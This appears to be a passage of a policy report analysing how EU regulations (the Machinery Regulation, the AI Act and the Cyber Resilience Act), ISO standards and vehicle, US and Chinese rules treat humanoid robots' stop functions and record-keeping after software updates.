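Much of the testing and record-keeping that a careful maker does after an update is still voluntary. Some of it becomes a legal duty in the European Union on 20 January 2027, when most of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, begins to apply. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and sets the safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service in the EU.

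Makers use a conformity assessment to show that they meet these requirements. They assess the risks, compile technical documentation, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Makers do this alone for most machines, but a few categories need an independent assessor, called a notified body. The assessment describes the robot as first sold, so the law must also specify which later changes require a new one.

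### When a software change counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(16), a new assessment is due after a "substantial modification", which has to meet four conditions:

1. Someone changes the machine "by physical or digital means" after its sale or first use.
2. The change is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer".
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
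4. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for that machine, including the conformity assessment. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt.

Suppose a humanoid robot walks at 1.0 m/s when new, and its maker has documented that later model updates may raise this to 1.5 m/s. Because the maker planned the change, the update isn't a substantial modification, even if it adds risk. But in a recital (an explanatory passage before the law's articles), the European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates that the maker foresees. The maker should therefore have examined how the robot stops at 1.5 m/s before selling the first one.

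If the maker has reason to believe that a robot it sold does not meet the requirements, it must also correct, withdraw or recall the robot immediately, and tell the national authorities if there is a risk to people. Universal Robots conceded that its drive-power fault broke the requirements of stop category 1 but saw no risk of injury. If an arm sold under the new rules had a similar fault, its maker would probably have to fix the fault but might conclude that it need not report it.

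The regulation does not define how specific a plan must be, so a maker could write "we will improve the walking model" and call every later release planned. The regulation is probably best read as treating an update as foreseen only if the maker assessed its risks, since the recital links the two. Experts are drafting an official guide, but it will not be binding, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

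An unplanned update from the manufacturer can be a substantial modification. If a faster gait makes the robot fall when it stops, and the fix is a fallback controller that takes a second step, that controller might count as an extra measure to ensure stability, though it is unclear whether the legislators meant "stability" to cover balancing software.

Suppose a warehouse company retrains the task policy on its own recordings, which the maker did not foresee, and the robot starts reaching across a walkway. If the site then needs a laser scanner wired into the safety controller, all four conditions are met and the warehouse company becomes the legal manufacturer. If a plain fence is enough, the conditions are not all met. Retraining that makes stops fail more often could also fall outside the definition, because the obvious remedy is to retrain again. Even then, EU law on work equipment would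 require the company, as an employer, to keep its machines safe for workers.

Resellers face a stricter test than customers. An importer or distributor is treated as the manufacturer if it modifies a robot in a way that compliance "might be affected", whether or not new protection is needed. A reseller that loads its own policy before delivery can therefore take on duties that a customer would not have if it loaded the same policy after delivery.

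A maker that supplies the retraining tool has presumably foreseen retraining, so much of the responsibility returns to the maker. The regulation forbids any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether an operator or the machine itself makes it, including while the machine is learning. A feature such as the Unitree G1's motion recording would therefore need limits that the owner cannot remove.

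In the third case, another company's app replaces the robot's list of stop endpoints, which disconnects the supervisor's button. This creates a hazard, but reconnecting the button fixes it, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. The robot's maker still has to ensure that connecting another device, even a remote one, does not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that lets any app silently disconnect its stop button seems to fail that requirement.

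The app company may have duties of its own. The regulation treats software as a "safety component" if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function and its failure would endanger people. An app that only plans routes would not qualify, but one with an emergency stop button could, and it would then need its own conformity assessment.

### What the robot must be able to do

Annex III of the regulation contains the technical requirements. Four of its sections bear most directly on remote stops and updates.

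| Section | What it requires of the stop | What it requires of software records |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1, control systems | Nothing may prevent the robot from stopping after a stop command; a failed wireless link must not create a hazard | A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload |
| 1.2.4.3, emergency stop | It works at all times and in every mode, acts as quickly as possible without adding risks, and does not restart the robot when released | Nothing specific |
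| 1.1.9, protection against corruption | A connected or remote device must not create a hazard | The robot can always show which software it needs to operate safely, and collects evidence of changes to its software or settings |
| 3.2.4, supervisory function | A supervisor can stop or start the robot remotely, or move it to a safe position and state; the robot cannot operate while this function is inactive | Nothing specific |

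A button on the robot's body can satisfy section 1.2.4.3, which does not require the emergency stop to be remote. The remote stop requirement is part of the supervisory function, which autonomous mobile machines must have "where relevant". Under the regulation, the supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the robot must send an alert when a dangerous situation requires intervention.

The supervisory function may be used to stop a robot or send it to a safe position, but not to steer it directly. A person who guides a machine by remote control is legally a driver, and other rules apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, or if the machine receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or receives no validation signal within a specified time.

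The last of these is a heartbeat with a timeout. The regulation sets no maximum timeout, so the maker has to justify the one it chooses in its risk assessment. The 18-hour timeout that Boston Dynamics' Spot accepts would be very hard to justify for a robot working near people.

Section 3.2.4 also allows the supervisor's actions only while the supervisor can see the robot and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the robot's protective devices are operational. Taken literally, this rule would mean that a broken camera disables the remote stop when the supervisor might need it most, which conflicts with the rule that nothing may impede stopping. The restriction makes sense for starting and moving a robot, and the official guide should limit it to those actions.

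The regulation's section on stopping, which includes the emergency stop, exempts a machine's travel, including walking. A separate rule requires a self-propelled machine to slow down and stop safely at every speed, with every load and on every surface and slope that the maker allows. An update that raises the permitted speed therefore needs evidence that the robot can stop safely at the new speed. A humanoid that walks while moving a box with its arms probably has to satisfy both sets of rules.

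An autonomous machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while following a supervisor's orders, so its maker cannot rely on the supervisor's reactions instead.

The record-keeping rules are useful but have gaps. The five-year log covers "safety software", and a maker might argue that a task policy isn't safety software, although it affects whether a stop succeeds. The duty to collect evidence of software changes is broader, but section 1.1.9 sets no retention period for that evidence. The five-year log is kept only to show conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, so this provision gives a site's safety manager no right to see it.

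None of the four sections requires a maker to repeat a stop test after an update, but Annex III requires that users be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and that the maker describe the test procedure where appropriate. A short stop test with the robot seated would be a natural way to meet this.

### When a learned controller needs an outside assessor

A notified body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports industry complaints that the meaning of this category is unsettled.

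Suppose a humanoid's maker trains a fallback controller and then freezes its weights. Whether a notified body must examine the controller depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". If the term covers anything produced by machine learning, the body must examine it, and the maker must return to that body with later changes that may affect conformity. If it covers only systems that keep learning after sale, the maker could itself certify a neural network that carries out the emergency stop. The wording seems to favour the narrower reading, although the risk of a fall is the same under both.

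### Robots outside the regulation

The regulation excludes road vehicles covered by EU vehicle-approval law, so robotaxis follow other rules. It also excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, or for research and temporary use in laboratories. A police robot dog may therefore need no supervisory function under this law, even if it patrols in public.

The regulation also excludes household appliances covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, such as the washing machines with Wi-Fi mentioned in its recitals. A maker might argue that a humanoid sold for housework is a household appliance, and the regulation does not clearly rule this out.

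### The dispute over the starting date

European machinery makers' associations asked the Commission to postpone sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 until 11 December 2027, arguing that the standards explaining how to comply would arrive too late. In an updated paper from early 2026, they estimated that compliance would cost more than €1 million per platform architecture.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected that the dangers of remote access to machines had been known for years, and that companies which had done nothing so far would not use the extra time. The unions are right about the danger, but the complaint about standards has some merit, because standards bodies were aiming to publish EN 50742, the European standard on protection against corruption, in October 2026, only three months before the deadline.

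At its April 2026 meeting with experts, the Commission expected no delay to the January date. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) confirmed in September that the date still stood.

### The AI Act's stop button

The EU's AI Act requires human control more explicitly. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Abruptly cutting power to a walking humanoid is unlikely to meet this requirement, because the robot could fall.

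Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider decided on them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This is stricter than the Machinery Regulation's "foreseen or planned" test, because the provider must have written the changes down.

In July 2026 the European Union amended both laws, so these rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14, so the stop requirement should carry over. The Commission does not have to reflect Article 43, which contains the rule on planned changes, so the looser wording may remain.

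EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the amendment reorganises duties and that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) is more critical and describes a two-year limbo. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show the driver or a safety representative why.

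The legal limbo is only partial. The AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products also start in August 2028, and the Machinery Regulation's stop requirements apply from January 2027. For self-evolving systems, that regulation also requires one year of data on safety-related decisions. But the data are again reserved for the authorities, so Ståhl and Romani's forklift driver would still have no right to them under this rule.

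### Security fixes under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including robots and their apps. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, deliver security updates separately from updates that change functions.

This rule would have helped the Universal Robots customers who got reversed safety signals along with the fix for the lockout fault. With a separate fix, they could have closed the security hole first and reprogrammed their other equipment later. But the rule applies only "where technically feasible", which gives makers some discretion, and a separate fix creates one more software combination to test.

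The Act also favours automatic security updates, with a way for users to opt out. Its recitals make an exception for industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations. A humanoid in a factory should fall within that exception.

### Standards for robots that balance

Standards are voluntary, but if the European Commission lists one in the Official Journal, EU authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. No published standard yet fits a humanoid in a factory.

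ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and their installation. The new edition has more detailed functional safety requirements and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety. According to BSI, the British standards body, this edition does not address the risks of robots that move around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes self-balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not cover industrial settings.

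ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, in workplaces the public cannot freely enter. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which committee members comment on the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. That would put publication in mid-2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

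Experts disagree about how strict such standards should be. Novanta, a technology company that is helping to draft ISO 25785-1, warns against overly prescriptive requirements. It wants the standard to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means of achieving them.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, objects to that kind of openness in another standard, the revision of ISO 13482. He complains that the proposed text covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026).

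Lee's argument seems stronger for a stop that has to keep working after updates. Novanta is right that a standard should not prescribe how a robot balances, because next year's controller may work differently. But a requirement that "the robot shall stop safely" means little without a common test. One maker could try 12 stops from a slow walk, another could try 3,000 at full load, and both could claim success. A standard could specify the floor, the load, the points in the stride when the stop is triggered and the number of trials, and still leave the design of the controller open.

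### How vehicle law handles updates

UN Regulation 156, which applies to road vehicles in the EU and many other countries, regulates updates much more directly. A carmaker needs a certified process for managing them. For each update, it must identify which other systems depend on the changed software, check that the update suits the target vehicles, and record whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the carmaker may need a new or extended approval before releasing the update.

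The rules also require the vehicle to return to an earlier version or go into a safe state if an update fails. The owner must be told what the update changes, and it must not be possible to drive the vehicle during installation if that would be unsafe.

The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent certificate for a robot maker's update process. A similar rule would suit humanoids because it would require makers to do an impact analysis before every release. The rule on returning to an earlier version would need an exception for versions with a known fault in the stop function.

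### The United States and China

The United States appears to have no federal rule requiring a robot's stop function to still work after a software update. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and machine-guarding rules apply to robots as they do to other equipment. The national robot safety standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, follows ISO 10218 and is voluntary. Companies that sell robots to consumers must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. A maker can face penalties or lawsuits after a bad update, but no federal agency has to approve the update first.

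China is writing standards for humanoid robots quickly. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the country's market regulator recently approved six national standards. The one it names covers how robots perceive their surroundings and has the prefix GB/T, which marks a recommended standard. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a draft government guideline aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on safety governance.

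None of these announcements mentions a duty to retest a humanoid's stop function after an update. China has had a mandatory standard on software updates for cars since January 2026, which its regulators could adapt for humanoids.
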